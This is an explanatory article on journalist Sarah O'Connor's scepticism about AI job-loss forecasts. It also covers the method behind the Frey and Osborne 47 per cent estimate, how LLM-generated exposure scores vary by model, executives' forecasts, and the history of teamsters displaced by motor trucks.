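# Sarah O'Connor on AI job-loss forecasts and automation hype

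## Who Sarah O'Connor is and how her view of automation changed

Sarah O'Connor is a British journalist who writes about work for the Financial Times (FT), where she is a columnist, reporter and associate editor. In June 2026 she published her first book, *We Are Not Machines*, a reporter's account of what AI and robots are doing to people's jobs. She distrusts two familiar predictions: that AI will put a large share of people out of a job, and that it will take over the dull parts of work and leave people the interesting ones. She was once drawn to the second, thinking that robots might simply get rid of a lot of bad jobs. Her reasons for giving up that hope underlie most of what she argues now.

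O'Connor joined the FT in 2007 as a graduate trainee. She went on to cover the US economy from Washington, the British economy from London and the financial crisis from Reykjavik, according to the Orwell Foundation's *Sarah O'Connor*. In 2018 she won the foundation's prize for exposing Britain's social evils, for a story about "shit life syndrome" in the seaside town of Blackpool. Parliament discussed that story and her investigation of clothing sweatshops in Leicester, according to *Reframing the debate from a binary discussion of winners and losers* (Yang, 2026), a Labour MP's review of the book. O'Connor therefore came to automation through reporting on bad jobs and the people who do them, and she tends to ask what it is like to work next to a new machine.

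Since October 2025 she has also co-written The AI Shift, a weekly FT newsletter on AI and work. Roush (2025) reported its launch on 23 October in *FT is launching an AI newsletter*. Her co-writer is John Burn-Murdoch, the FT's chief data reporter, who shared the 2018 Orwell Prize with her. They do different kinds of work, and a chart or conclusion in the newsletter may be his rather than hers. Their launch statements in InPublishing's *FT launches new weekly newsletter* differ a little. Burn-Murdoch talked about strong claims on both sides of the jobs debate and finding "the signal amongst the noise". O'Connor said she wanted to learn from readers how AI was changing their professions.

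*We Are Not Machines* came out in Britain on 4 June 2026, according to The Times Bookshop (*We Are Not Machines*). Her publisher had earlier announced it under a gloomier title, *Human Robots* (Penguin). Klassekampen's *Hva om KI ikke stjeler jobben din* (2026), a Norwegian newspaper article, traces the final title to the slogan of a 1969 miners' strike in Kiruna, Sweden, "Vi är ej maskiner" ("We are not machines"). The book has nine chapters in three parts, on the mind, the body and the soul. Flanagan's *What are we building?* (2026) lists coders, translators, drivers, warehouse workers, miners and screenwriters among the people in it.

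### From Rugeley to the robot warehouse

O'Connor's thinking about robots goes back to Rugeley, a small English town where an Amazon warehouse had replaced the coal mine at the centre of the local economy. The FT published her report, "Amazon unpacked", in February 2013. Business Insider India's *An Inside Look At The Pretty Miserable Working Conditions* (2013) summarised it, crediting her, by 9 February.

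The report described hundreds of people in orange vests pushing trolleys across a floor as big as nine football pitches. Handheld computers showed them where to walk and what to pick up, and timed them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Notes* (2013), which praised the piece, quotes her estimate that a worker might walk seven to 15 miles a day. Amazon's software set the route, so pickers (the workers who collect goods for orders) had little left to decide. Macroresilience's *"Human" Automation* reproduces a passage in which an Amazon manager openly acknowledged this to her: "You're sort of like a robot, but in human form."

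Many of the workers she interviewed at the time had noticed this too, and said things like "I feel as if I'm treated like a robot", she told Allen in *The real risk of AI*, an interview about the book. She reacted by thinking that if the job turned people into robots, "why not bring on the actual robots then?" She thought some dull jobs that treat people badly were worth losing. The Spectator Australia's *Will robots simply bore us to extinction?* (2026) traces the same view to an FT column she wrote about a decade before the book.

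There were good reasons for the hope. Pickers got blisters, and some covered their feet in Vaseline before a shift. But according to the 2013 report, Amazon had recently bought a robot company and still expected to keep plenty of people, because they coped much better with the range of shapes it sold. Whether the robots would be good for those workers depended on what was left for them to do, which "bring on the robots" didn't address.

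By February 2021 O'Connor had changed her mind in print, in a column headlined "Why I was wrong to be optimistic about robots". Its subheading, which Casilli (2021), a professor at Telecom Paris, shared on 10 February, read "Humans are being crunched into a robot system working at a robot pace". Employers had automated part of a job and left people to keep up with that part. Readers discussing the column under Boing Boing's *Sarah “O’” Connor tells the Financial Times why she was wrong* singled out her example of a warehouse robot named Chuck. In one reader's retelling, Chuck could have followed the worker, but managers had it lead because workers left to themselves go at a speed that keeps them healthy.

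She also cited injury figures, according to VentureBeat's summary of the column. They came from an analysis of Amazon's internal records for more than 150 warehouses by the Center for Investigative Reporting, an American non-profit newsroom. Injury rates had risen in each of the previous four years and were 50 per cent higher in the warehouses that had robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Tech Brew pointed out that this is a correlation, and warehouses with robots may differ from the others in other ways. A plausible explanation is that the robots were fast, Amazon raised its production quotas to match, and people hurt themselves trying to meet them. Amazon disputed the way the newsroom classed injuries as serious and said that the generous recovery time it allowed inflated the numbers.

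"Dehumanization and intensification of work is not inevitable", O'Connor wrote. She did not say that robots should stay out of warehouses, but she asked employers to design the work around "the strengths and frailties of the humans", to give workers a way to raise problems and suggest fixes, and to give them a share of the productivity gains. A fair amount of the 2026 book already appears here in brief.

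O'Connor had not quite given up her old hope for automation. When Amazon opened a new warehouse full of robots near Birmingham, she visited to find out, she told Allen, "whether things were going as I'd hoped they would be". She discusses the visit in Info-Tech Research Group's podcast interview *AI CEOs Are Lying About the Future of Work* (the title is the host's wording, not hers). There she accepts Amazon's claim that the job is now safer, and adds that injury rates in its warehouses have been falling as automation has increased. The 2021 injury figures therefore look like a poor guide to the later trend. She now objects to the robot warehouse because some of its workers told her the job has become more boring and more lonely.

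She now calls her earlier belief that technology would clear away bad work by itself "hopelessly naive". She still thinks technology can make work better if a lot of people work hard to make that happen. Her model is the Industrial Revolution, which eventually benefited society as a whole, but only after generations of workers had formed trade unions to get a fairer share of the gains and parliamentarians had fought for safety rules and an end to child labour.

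### The two stories she rejects

O'Connor started the book partly out of irritation. Her inbox kept filling up with AI predictions, economic models and bold statements from technology companies, and she learned very little from them. In the Info-Tech interview she sorts them into utopian and dystopian stories. In the utopian story, people hand the monotonous parts of their jobs to machines and spend their time on the creative and human parts, perhaps for three days a week. In the dystopian one, half of white-collar workers lose their jobs, and soon there is hardly anything people can do better than machines, so most people can no longer earn a living by working.

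She notices that both assume there will be less work, even though they sound like opposites. Few people seem to have expected that workers might stay just as busy in jobs they liked less.

She has two complaints about both stories. The first is that they are predictions, made when people could already observe AI changing workplaces. The second is that they come from people at the top. Some run technology companies and have a product to sell, so she does not regard them as impartial. Others are senior economists. She says she respects their work but finds it rather abstract, because they match lists of what AI can do against lists of what jobs involve, far from the people who do those jobs.

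Neither complaint shows that a forecast is false. A salesman's prediction can come true, and a warehouse today is limited evidence of what it will look like in ten years, especially if the technology is improving quickly. The complaints are better reasons to go and report, which she did, choosing workplaces where the disruption had already begun. She "met very few people that had completely lost their jobs" to AI or robotics, and few who felt freed from drudgery either. But a reporter who visits workplaces mostly meets the people who still work there, and can easily miss those who left or were never hired. Her interviews are therefore good evidence about how jobs are changing, but much weaker evidence about how many are disappearing.

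Another of O'Connor's objections, which may matter more, is that forecasts tend to leave out how people see change coming and change occupations. She gave Allen the example of the original teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. From about 1900 it was clear that motor trucks would replace them, but trucks did not become widespread until after the First World War. In the years between, young people went into other trades and the profession grew older. A forecast that maps out winners and losers in today's labour market assumes that everyone will stay in their current occupations. O'Connor makes a similar point about calling AI a "wave" or a "tsunami", which suggests a force of nature that people can only prepare for and clean up after. "New technology doesn't just unfold", she writes in a passage that Flanagan quotes; people make it and decide how to bring it into a workplace.

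### Task, exposure, adoption and job quality

The economists O'Connor has in mind divide each job into tasks, such as checking a translation or picking an item off a shelf. They then compare the tasks with what AI can do and score the job's *exposure*, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Broadly similar exercises produce the figures in newspapers for the share of all jobs that technology could automate or affect. The best known is Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent. O'Connor admits that journalists like her enjoy writing about such figures. Her trouble with exposure is that a job with a high score may improve, get worse or vanish.

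One reason is that somebody has to put the technology to use. *Adoption*, the process by which workplaces take up a tool and reorganise around it, can lag far behind the tool's existence. The Irish Times' *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* (2026), a reprinted FT column, describes how Kroger, an American supermarket chain, announced the closure of three of its eight robotic warehouses while expanding its use of gig workers to do customers' shopping. The machines worked, but they were expensive, and because groceries are a low-margin business, such a warehouse needs a steady and predictable flow of orders to pay for itself.

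O'Connor cares most about *job quality*, which means pay, pace, safety, variety, companionship, skill and control at work, as distinct from the number of jobs. A country could keep every job it has while those jobs got worse, and its employment figures would stay the same.

### "Robotising ourselves"

The book's central question, as quoted in the Spectator Australia, is "We think we're robotising our work, but what if we're actually robotising ourselves?"

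She first means something that happens on the job. Machines can usually do only part of a job, so employers rebuild the work around that part and fit people into the gaps, where a machine sets their pace and sometimes is used to assess their performance. The unhappiest workers she met were in this position, whether they packed boxes or translated television subtitles. Others worked with equally advanced machines and liked it. She told Allen that the difference depended less on the technology than on whether people felt the machines were working for them or they were working for the machines, and that this often went back to who had a say when the employer brought the machines in.

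She also means a change in how people think of themselves. In the Info-Tech interview, she points out that people describe themselves as burned out, or as needing to disconnect or switch off, which are all phrases for machines, when a tired mammal just needs a rest. In her Irish Times column *The human brain is not a machine* (2026), she argues that comparing brains with computers invites people to see themselves as second-rate versions of AI agents. She worries that people who keep hearing that machines do everything better may stop practising what they are good at. Several translators independently told her that the language people use around them was getting flatter, as if people had begun to imitate the machine-written text they read all day. She can also imagine many people coming to prefer an endlessly patient AI companion to the give and take of a human friendship.

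This part of her thesis is itself a prediction. It rests on a few translators' impressions and what she calls "a plausible future", which is much thinner evidence than her reporting from workplaces. She presents it as a fear, telling Allen that people "will just retreat" from what they are capable of, "and that's how the machines catch up with us".

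## What estimates of jobs at risk measure, and what they leave out

The 47 per cent figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a working paper on American jobs that an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford put out in September 2013. They asked how susceptible jobs were to computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Their figure has a specific meaning, which is easiest to see from how they calculated it.

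### From 70 labels to 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation, and got usable data on 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 they felt surest about and gave each a one or a zero. An occupation got a one only if state-of-the-art equipment with enough data could do every task in it, if necessary after somebody had simplified the task. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a one, according to *Behind the headline number* (2019), a detailed examination of the method by the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland.

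That left 632 occupations without a label. Frey and Osborne thought that for another decade or two, machines would struggle to handle awkward objects in cluttered places, come up with original ideas and deal with other people. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent these "bottlenecks", including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The dexterity scale gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of a low level and open-heart surgery as an example of a high one. The researchers then used the nine ratings for the 70 labelled occupations to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones.

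Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which can pick up relationships that aren't straight lines, such as a rating that matters only when another one is high. For each occupation, the classifier produces a score, f, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give probabilities closer to one.

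Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. That is a good result, but the classifier was reproducing the researchers' own opinions. They accepted that their labels were "noisy", and that nobody could know whether an occupation was truly computerisable until somebody had computerised it.

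Finally, they classed an occupation as high risk if its probability was 0.7 or more. Those occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers in 2010, with another 19 per cent in medium-risk occupations and 33 per cent in low-risk ones. The 47 per cent is therefore the share of workers whose occupation, as a whole, scored 0.7 or more, not the chance that any one of them will lose a job.

The 0.7 cut-off for high risk is arbitrary, and a different choice would have changed the headline figure. When Coelli and Borland lowered the cut-off to 0.5, the high-risk share rose to 64 per cent, and at 0.9 it fell to 31 per cent.

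### What they claimed and how people reported it

Frey and Osborne were careful, at least in places, to say that they were estimating what machines would be technically able to replace, without putting a date on it. They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out future wages and the price of equipment, although a firm has little reason to buy a machine while labour is cheap. They also left out regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear. Because they counted only occupations that machines could take over completely, their estimates didn't cover machines that do part of a job and free up time for the rest.

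Elsewhere in the same paper, they went further and suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the high-risk occupations likely to go "relatively soon", perhaps over the next decade or two. A journalist who read this as a forecast had some basis for doing so.

Most people seem to have read the estimate as a prediction. Williams (2020), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, a New Statesman interview, called it a "startling prediction" that 47 per cent of American jobs would be at risk by the 2030s. The Oxford Martin School, where the study was produced, also used the words "at risk" in *Robot-proof* (2019). That phrase probably caused much of the misreading, since in the study it meant that a machine could do the work, while to most workers it means that they may soon be out of a job. Williams reported that Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers used the same method, as did the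 Bank of England, with a figure of 35 per cent for Britain.

The paper had almost 12,000 citations by 2023, according to Dunn's New Statesman interview with Frey (*Carl Benedikt Frey*, 2023). The paper was Frey's first published work as a postdoctoral researcher, and he told Dunn he had not expected it to get so much attention.

### Accountants, and a rival figure of 9 per cent

The hand-labelling is the weakest step, because everything after it depends on those 70 labels. Coelli and Borland point out that accountants and auditors were labelled as automatable. The O\*NET description of that occupation includes interpreting records in order to give advice, and its tasks include interviewing staff and designing the systems that automate accounts. It is hard to see how anyone who had read the list closely could have judged in 2013 that a machine would do all of it. The labellers also had to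 assume that "big data" was available, which leaves out the work of collecting information, a large part of many skilled jobs.

Frey and Osborne named manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their estimated probabilities of automation are higher, on average, in occupations that need more dexterity. Coelli and Borland suspect that the labels caused this.

They also doubt that every job in an occupation would vanish together. One person may do far more automatable work than another with the same job title. In work for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz and colleagues tried to allow for this. They used a survey in which workers report which tasks they do, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a new probability for each worker. By this method, only 9 per cent of American jobs were at risk.

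The 9 per cent figure has problems of its own, though people often treat it as the corrected version of the 47. The survey sorts workers into 39 broad groups of occupations, and Coelli and Borland think this coarseness, rather than real differences between people with the same job, explains most of the gap between the two figures. Grouping occupations together tends to pull probabilities towards the middle, so fewer exceed a high cut-off. The recalculation also starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it is not an independent assessment of what machines can do. If the first estimate was wrong about accountants, some of that error carries over into the second.

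### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Enough time has passed to compare Frey and Osborne's probabilities with what happened next. The comparison is slightly unfair because they said they were not forecasting employment. Coelli and Borland therefore checked only whether occupations with higher probabilities had done worse than the others, for whatever mix of reasons.

Between 2013 and 2018, employment in the occupations Frey and Osborne had put at high risk grew by about 7.4 per cent, against nearly 11 per cent elsewhere. One of those high-risk occupations, personal care aides, almost doubled in number, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Economists could have predicted most of the slower growth from the older and simpler idea that computers replace routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent, while the other broad groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Once Coelli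 and Borland accounted for routine work, they could not reliably detect any further predictive value in Frey and Osborne's probabilities. However, the estimate looked a decade or two ahead, so five years is early to judge it.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that from 2019 to 2024 employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and that low-risk occupations did better than either. Some of the individual results appear to support the 2013 paper. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and the number of switchboard operators by 47 per cent.

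The averages are fragile, however. The researchers could match only 70 occupations, all from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's Copilot assistant was most and least applicable, so the sample is not a cross-section of the economy. The high-risk figure also seems to be a simple average of 36 occupations, which gives tiny occupations the same weight as huge ones. Employment of fashion models rose by 131 per cent, and without them the average fall would be about 6 per cent instead of 3. The period also includes the pandemic, which greatly affected employment for reasons unrelated to automation.

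Broady and colleagues also reexamined the bottlenecks, and their findings may be the more serious problem for the original estimate. Generative AI can now write passable jokes and music and a lot of computer code, and it does well on tests of emotional intelligence. Writing, editing and programming, which Frey and Osborne had mostly considered safe, are now among the tasks where Copilot is most useful. The 2013 probabilities are therefore based on an outdated view of what machines can do.

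### Asking AI what AI can do

Researchers have since moved on to exposure scores. The most widely used set comes from "GPTs are GPTs", a paper that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere first released in 2023. According to Imas in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the paper's main finding was that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 per cent. This is a looser test than Frey and Osborne's, because a job can count as highly exposed even if nobody could automate all of it.

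It would take people a long time to score thousands of tasks. In *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, an issue of the Financial Times' The AI Shift, John Burn-Murdoch explains that the widely used scores came from GPT-4, one of OpenAI's own earlier models. He finds this perfectly defensible. But most of the headline-making studies of AI and jobs use that one set of scores, so it matters whether another model would have produced the same ones.

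Michelle Yin of Northwestern University and her co-authors gave GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same question and task descriptions for all 705 occupations in the US coding scheme. The share of occupations with high exposure ranged from 14 per cent with Gemini to 51 per cent with Claude, Yin writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). Burn-Murdoch notes that the exposure figure for economists was 10 per cent with GPT-4, just over 50 per cent with GPT-5 and 80 per cent with Claude.

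The choice of model also changed a more important result, the estimated effect of AI on employment. When the researchers compared exposure with employment, using the same employment data and method for both models, GPT-4's scores suggested that AI had slightly reduced employment, while Gemini's suggested a slight increase.

Some results are less sensitive to the choice of exposure measure. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study in which Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis of unemployment with several measures and reached broadly the same conclusion each time. Burn-Murdoch recommends that everyone do this, and place more trust in findings that hold up when the model changes. Yin likewise wants researchers to publish a range, and she still thinks the scores are useful for showing where AI's abilities are advancing fastest. But the technology analyst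 Benedict Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, calls the whole exercise an attempt at "predicting something that cannot be predicted".

In her short contribution to that issue of the newsletter, O'Connor says she already took exposure measures "with a spoonful of salt". She mostly wonders whether people turned down for a job by an AI system will start asking for a second opinion from a different model. Despite her scepticism, she also asks Burn-Murdoch whether, if newer models give higher scores, that might be because AI can now do more, which would make those scores "quite useful information".

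GPT-5 rated jobs as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, and Yin attributes some of the increase to newer models having information about recent AI abilities that GPT-4 lacked. But GPT-4's scores most closely match how people actually use AI at work, though he allows that the newer scores may match better in a couple of years, once usage has caught up. His larger worry is that the models interpret the question differently. Claude counts managing people as something AI can do, so it rates chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rates the same jobs very low.

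Gemini 2.5 is much newer than GPT-4 but produced the lowest scores of the four, so progress in AI can't be the whole explanation. A rise in scores from one version of a model to the next may well be informative, but the level of any single score depends heavily on how its rater interpreted the question.

### O'Connor's objections

O'Connor directs her criticism at such estimates in general, not at Frey and Osborne by name. She thinks jobs don't divide into tasks as neatly as the method requires. Economists break every job into its tasks "as if that's a kind of easy thing to do", she told Info-Tech Research Group. In *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026), an FT essay reprinted in The Irish Times, she gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within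 five years. There are more radiologists now than in 2016. Part of her explanation is that reading scans is only a portion of their work.

This criticism is fair when applied to anyone who adds up exposed tasks and calls the total a number of lost jobs. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* agrees that it is a mistake to treat a job as a checklist and cross off the exposed items, but it still considers tasks the right place to begin. Some evidence suggests that task data can explain why jobs survive. Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller found that when AI affects only a few of a worker's tasks, the worker can put more effort into the others, so AI replaces many tasks while overall employment changes only modestly.

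O'Connor also complains that the estimates vary widely. One says AI exposes 40 per cent of the world's jobs, another puts the number at 300 million, and a third suggests that perhaps only 92 million are at risk. Yin's results support her, as does Cohere (2026), an AI company, which reports that scores from different institutions correlate weakly and sometimes negatively. Some of the variation is to be expected, because the number of jobs AI might affect should differ from the number that might disappear.

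O'Connor's best objection is still that even a perfect exposure score would not show what happens to the job. She mentions local journalists in Cleveland, Ohio, whose employer has told them that AI will now write their stories. The FT, where O'Connor is a journalist, has said that people will go on writing its articles. She and the Cleveland journalists would presumably get the same score on an occupational index.

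O'Connor's underlying complaint is about the question itself. She borrows it from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built one of the first chatbots at MIT in the 1960s and came to think that listing what computers will and won't be able to do was a "sterile exercise". He wanted people to ask what computers ought to do. That is a reason to debate more than forecasts, but forecasts can still help someone choosing a career at 18, who has to guess what employers will do.

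### One exposure score, several outcomes

An invented example shows how little we can infer from the score. Suppose a firm employs 100 people to write reports, and each report takes ten hours, four for drafting and six for everything else. AI can speed up the drafting, so 40 per cent of the job is exposed. If the firm buys a tool that halves drafting time, each report takes eight hours, and labour per report falls by 20 per cent.

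If each person worked 160 hours a month, the firm used to produce 1,600 reports a month. How many people it needs now depends on how many reports it can sell.

| Change in output | Reports a month | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 80 |
| Up 10 per cent | 1,760 | 88 |
| Up 25 per cent | 2,000 | 100 |
| Up 50 per cent | 2,400 | 120 |

Employment stays the same if output rises by exactly 25 per cent, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. It falls if output rises by less and grows if output rises by more. The exposure score is 40 per cent in every row.

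Whether output rises depends largely on customers. If labour is the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, reports become 20 per cent cheaper, and customers can buy 25 per cent more of them for the same total. They may well do so if they had been going without reports they wanted. If they already had all the reports they could use, the firm no longer needs 20 of its people. O'Connor gives growing demand as another reason why there are still so many radiologists. Burn-Murdoch writes in *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses* that the most exposed occupations have so far been as likely to grow as to shrink.

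The same arithmetic is less comforting when AI takes over more of the job. If AI halves the labour in each report, output has to double to keep everyone employed, and if it removes 90 per cent, output has to rise tenfold. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent could expand to fill the day. The Economic Innovation Group replies that lawyers in this position might have less legal work to do, and there might be fewer of them. So exposure is some guide to what happens to jobs, and a better one when exposure is high, because demand would then have to grow extraordinarily to make up for the labour saved.

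Even in the row where all 100 people stay, their work has changed, because drafting now fills 25 per cent of their time instead of 40. They may be pleased if they spend the freed time talking to clients, but probably not if they spend it filling in compliance forms.

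## Vendor claims and the pace of adoption

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic made what is probably the best-known forecast of job losses from AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), paraphrasing its interview with him, reports his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (2026) omits "entry-level" and says Amodei predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs, a far bigger claim. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, did make that claim about American workers, according to Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025).

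Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set a shorter deadline in an interview with the FT early in 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes two predictions from it. AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", and in the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. TechSpot recast these predictions as AI replacing most white-collar jobs, and the columnist Ezra Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, recast them as AI replacing most white-collar work.

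Suleyman later objected that he had said tasks, and "that does not mean jobs", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. He is right about the wording, and a job can continue after many of its tasks are automated. Still, a lawyer who hears that AI will soon do most of what lawyers do at a computer could reasonably worry. Suleyman's deadline falls in 2027, so it is too early to say his forecast was wrong.

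By May 2026 some of the alarm had gone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear by then. Rogelberg reports that Altman had tried letting AI answer his emails and Slack messages but had gone back to answering them himself. Altman added that the risk might still prove real. That month Amodei talked about people expanding the last 10 per cent of a job to fill their day.

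Amodei's retreat was brief. In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026). In September Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market, which Jassem (2026) reported under the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, nearly as gloomy as his original forecast. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) was still reporting his warning in late November. But in July Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

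### Sellers, buyers and the tsunami

O'Connor distrusts forecasts from people with a product to sell, and she thinks those forecasts influence buyers. She told Info-Tech Research Group that executives are afraid of being left behind, and that AI companies have noticed this and "played upon it". She reminds managers that a later entrant can win, as Facebook did against Myspace, and that an early one may not last, as Ask Jeeves didn't. Some companies that rushed to use AI have embarrassed themselves with reports full of invented facts. She hears a similar anxiety from politicians, who worry about looking anti-technology, although people can object to one technology without opposing them all, just as they can object to heroin without opposing paracetamol.

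O'Connor objects to the word "tsunami", though she admits in her June essay in The Irish Times that she has used such language herself. In her view, the metaphor leaves people with nothing to do but prepare and clean up, and it casts technology executives as "earnest weathermen" who expect thanks for the warning. Allen, paraphrasing the book, adds that a public that feels powerless is useful to companies hoping to avoid regulation.

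Amodei fits this description in one respect, because in June he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, which address job losses after they happen. But O'Connor's essay also quotes Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, asking for outside critics to tell AI companies when they are failing. His request suggests that he doesn't want the public to feel helpless.

A bigger weakness of the argument from self-interest is that it can explain almost anything an executive says. A frightening forecast advertises a powerful product, but a soothing one may help to sell shares. Rogelberg points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public when their leaders softened their tone. If the same motive can produce both forecasts, it doesn't help anyone choose between them. To choose, we need to know whether and how a working tool leads to a smaller payroll.

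### From a working tool to a smaller payroll

Adoption starts with buying the tool, and fear of being left behind may make this the quickest step, but companies can also pull back. Uber's chief operating officer said AI costs were getting "harder to justify", weeks after its technology chief had used up the 2026 budget, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Outsiders can sometimes block adoption too. O'Connor says radiologists have kept their jobs partly because insurers are nervous that a faulty autonomous system could make more mistakes, and make them faster, than any radiologist having a bad day.

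Adoption also depends on whether the tool suits the work. O'Connor says employers often complain that their staff aren't adopting AI fast enough, but when she looks into it, she often finds that the tools don't do the job very well. The people who design the tools don't know the companies that buy them. She has noticed some firms adapting cheaper models with help from their own experts, which should improve the fit but takes time and needs willing employees.

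O'Connor finds that adoption is also often slow because people are unwilling to use the tools when they suspect their employer's long-term plans. She told Allen that people who feel forced to use an awkward tool start to resist it, so a manager who insists may get less adoption than one who lets people experiment. This is an impression from her interviews, and she doesn't estimate the length of the delay.

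Even when staff are keen and a tool does its task quickly, work can pile up elsewhere. O'Connor gives the example of a tool that looks faster until the firm has to find five more people to review what it produces. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) likewise suggests that extra output from AI could create more co-ordination and decision-making work.

A bottleneck in code review can limit the gains from AI. A hypothetical team of programmers writes ten changes to its program a week and has enough reviewers to check 12. AI doubles the number it writes to 20, but the team can still release only 12. Releases therefore rise by 20 per cent, and eight unchecked changes join the queue every week.

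Estimating this team's output of finished software from the increase in coding would give a figure that is far too high. If the firm hired more reviewers or found a safe way to automate reviewing, it could get more of the benefit.

Getting the rest of the gains usually means redesigning the work. Amazon rebuilt the whole process at its new warehouse around what robots could and couldn't do, rather than swapping people for robots one for one as O'Connor had expected. She estimates that each worker there now picks three or four times as many items an hour. Similarly, she thinks economies grow mostly through new goods and services, and much less through everyone becoming 10 per cent more productive.

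One would expect a firm to need fewer people only after all this, and even then it can shrink by not replacing those who leave. But employers can cut back before then. In September 2025 Axios reported that all 20 chief executives it had recently spoken to privately were scaling back their hiring plans because of AI. Some employers lay people off for reasons that have little to do with what the tools can do. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can help to pay for AI, and that AI has become a convenient explanation for any cut.

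Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses the label "patient" for people who expect brittle tools and the difficulty of managing change to slow adoption, and O'Connor belongs in that camp on this question. The best reply comes from the "alarmed" camp, which argues that a new company built around AI has no suspicious staff to persuade or old process to redesign, so it could take customers from firms still working through the steps above. O'Connor met the founder of one such company, a business student in New York who couldn't get an interview at an investment bank and decided to compete with the banks instead.

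### The teamsters

O'Connor's column about the teamsters shows that people can react to a machine well before it arrives. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023), an economic study of the same episode, suggests that the rise of motor trucks became predictable in roughly 1910, a little later than she does. The United States had about 10,000 registered trucks that year and more than a million by 1920.

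The census counted 421,983 teamsters in 1910, 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930, according to *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The number fell by 17 per cent in the first decade and 49 per cent in the second. In the 1910s, about a third fewer 30-year-olds entered the trade than in the decade before, while more older men joined. Teamsters' pay, measured in five cities, rose between 1917 and 1919 relative to similar trades, then fell sharply in the 1920s.

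It seems strange that pay should rise in a doomed occupation. Cavounidis and colleagues explain it with a model in which a career has two periods. A young worker joins if

(w₁ − d) + δ(E[w₂] − d) > 0

where w₁ is the wage now, E[w₂] is the wage they expect in the second period, d is the least they would accept for a period of this work, and δ is a number between zero and one that shrinks the value of later pay.

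Suppose the wage is 100, trucks would cut it to 40, and there is an even chance that they arrive by the second period. The expected later wage is then 70. A young man who wants at least 90 per period gains 10 now but expects to lose 20 later, so (leaving out δ for simplicity) he does not join. An older man with the same minimum but only one period left to work gains 10 and joins. To attract the young man, the wage would have to rise to about 107 until trucks arrived. The researchers call this extra pay an "obsolescence rent".

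The history fits the model fairly well, though dread can't explain all of the fall in the 1910s. The number of trucks grew a hundredfold that decade, so by its end some were presumably already replacing teamsters, and the First World War disrupted wages and hiring everywhere.

O'Connor finds this encouraging because it shows that people are not passive and find their way around a threat. Young people who stayed out of the trade did avoid being stuck in it, and young teamsters who left were much more likely than older ones to become truck drivers. But the occupation still lost 58 per cent of its workers in 20 years. A prediction in 1910 that trucks would destroy most teamsters' jobs would have been right, and a critic who pointed out in 1915 that there were still plenty of horses would have missed that young people were already staying out of the trade.

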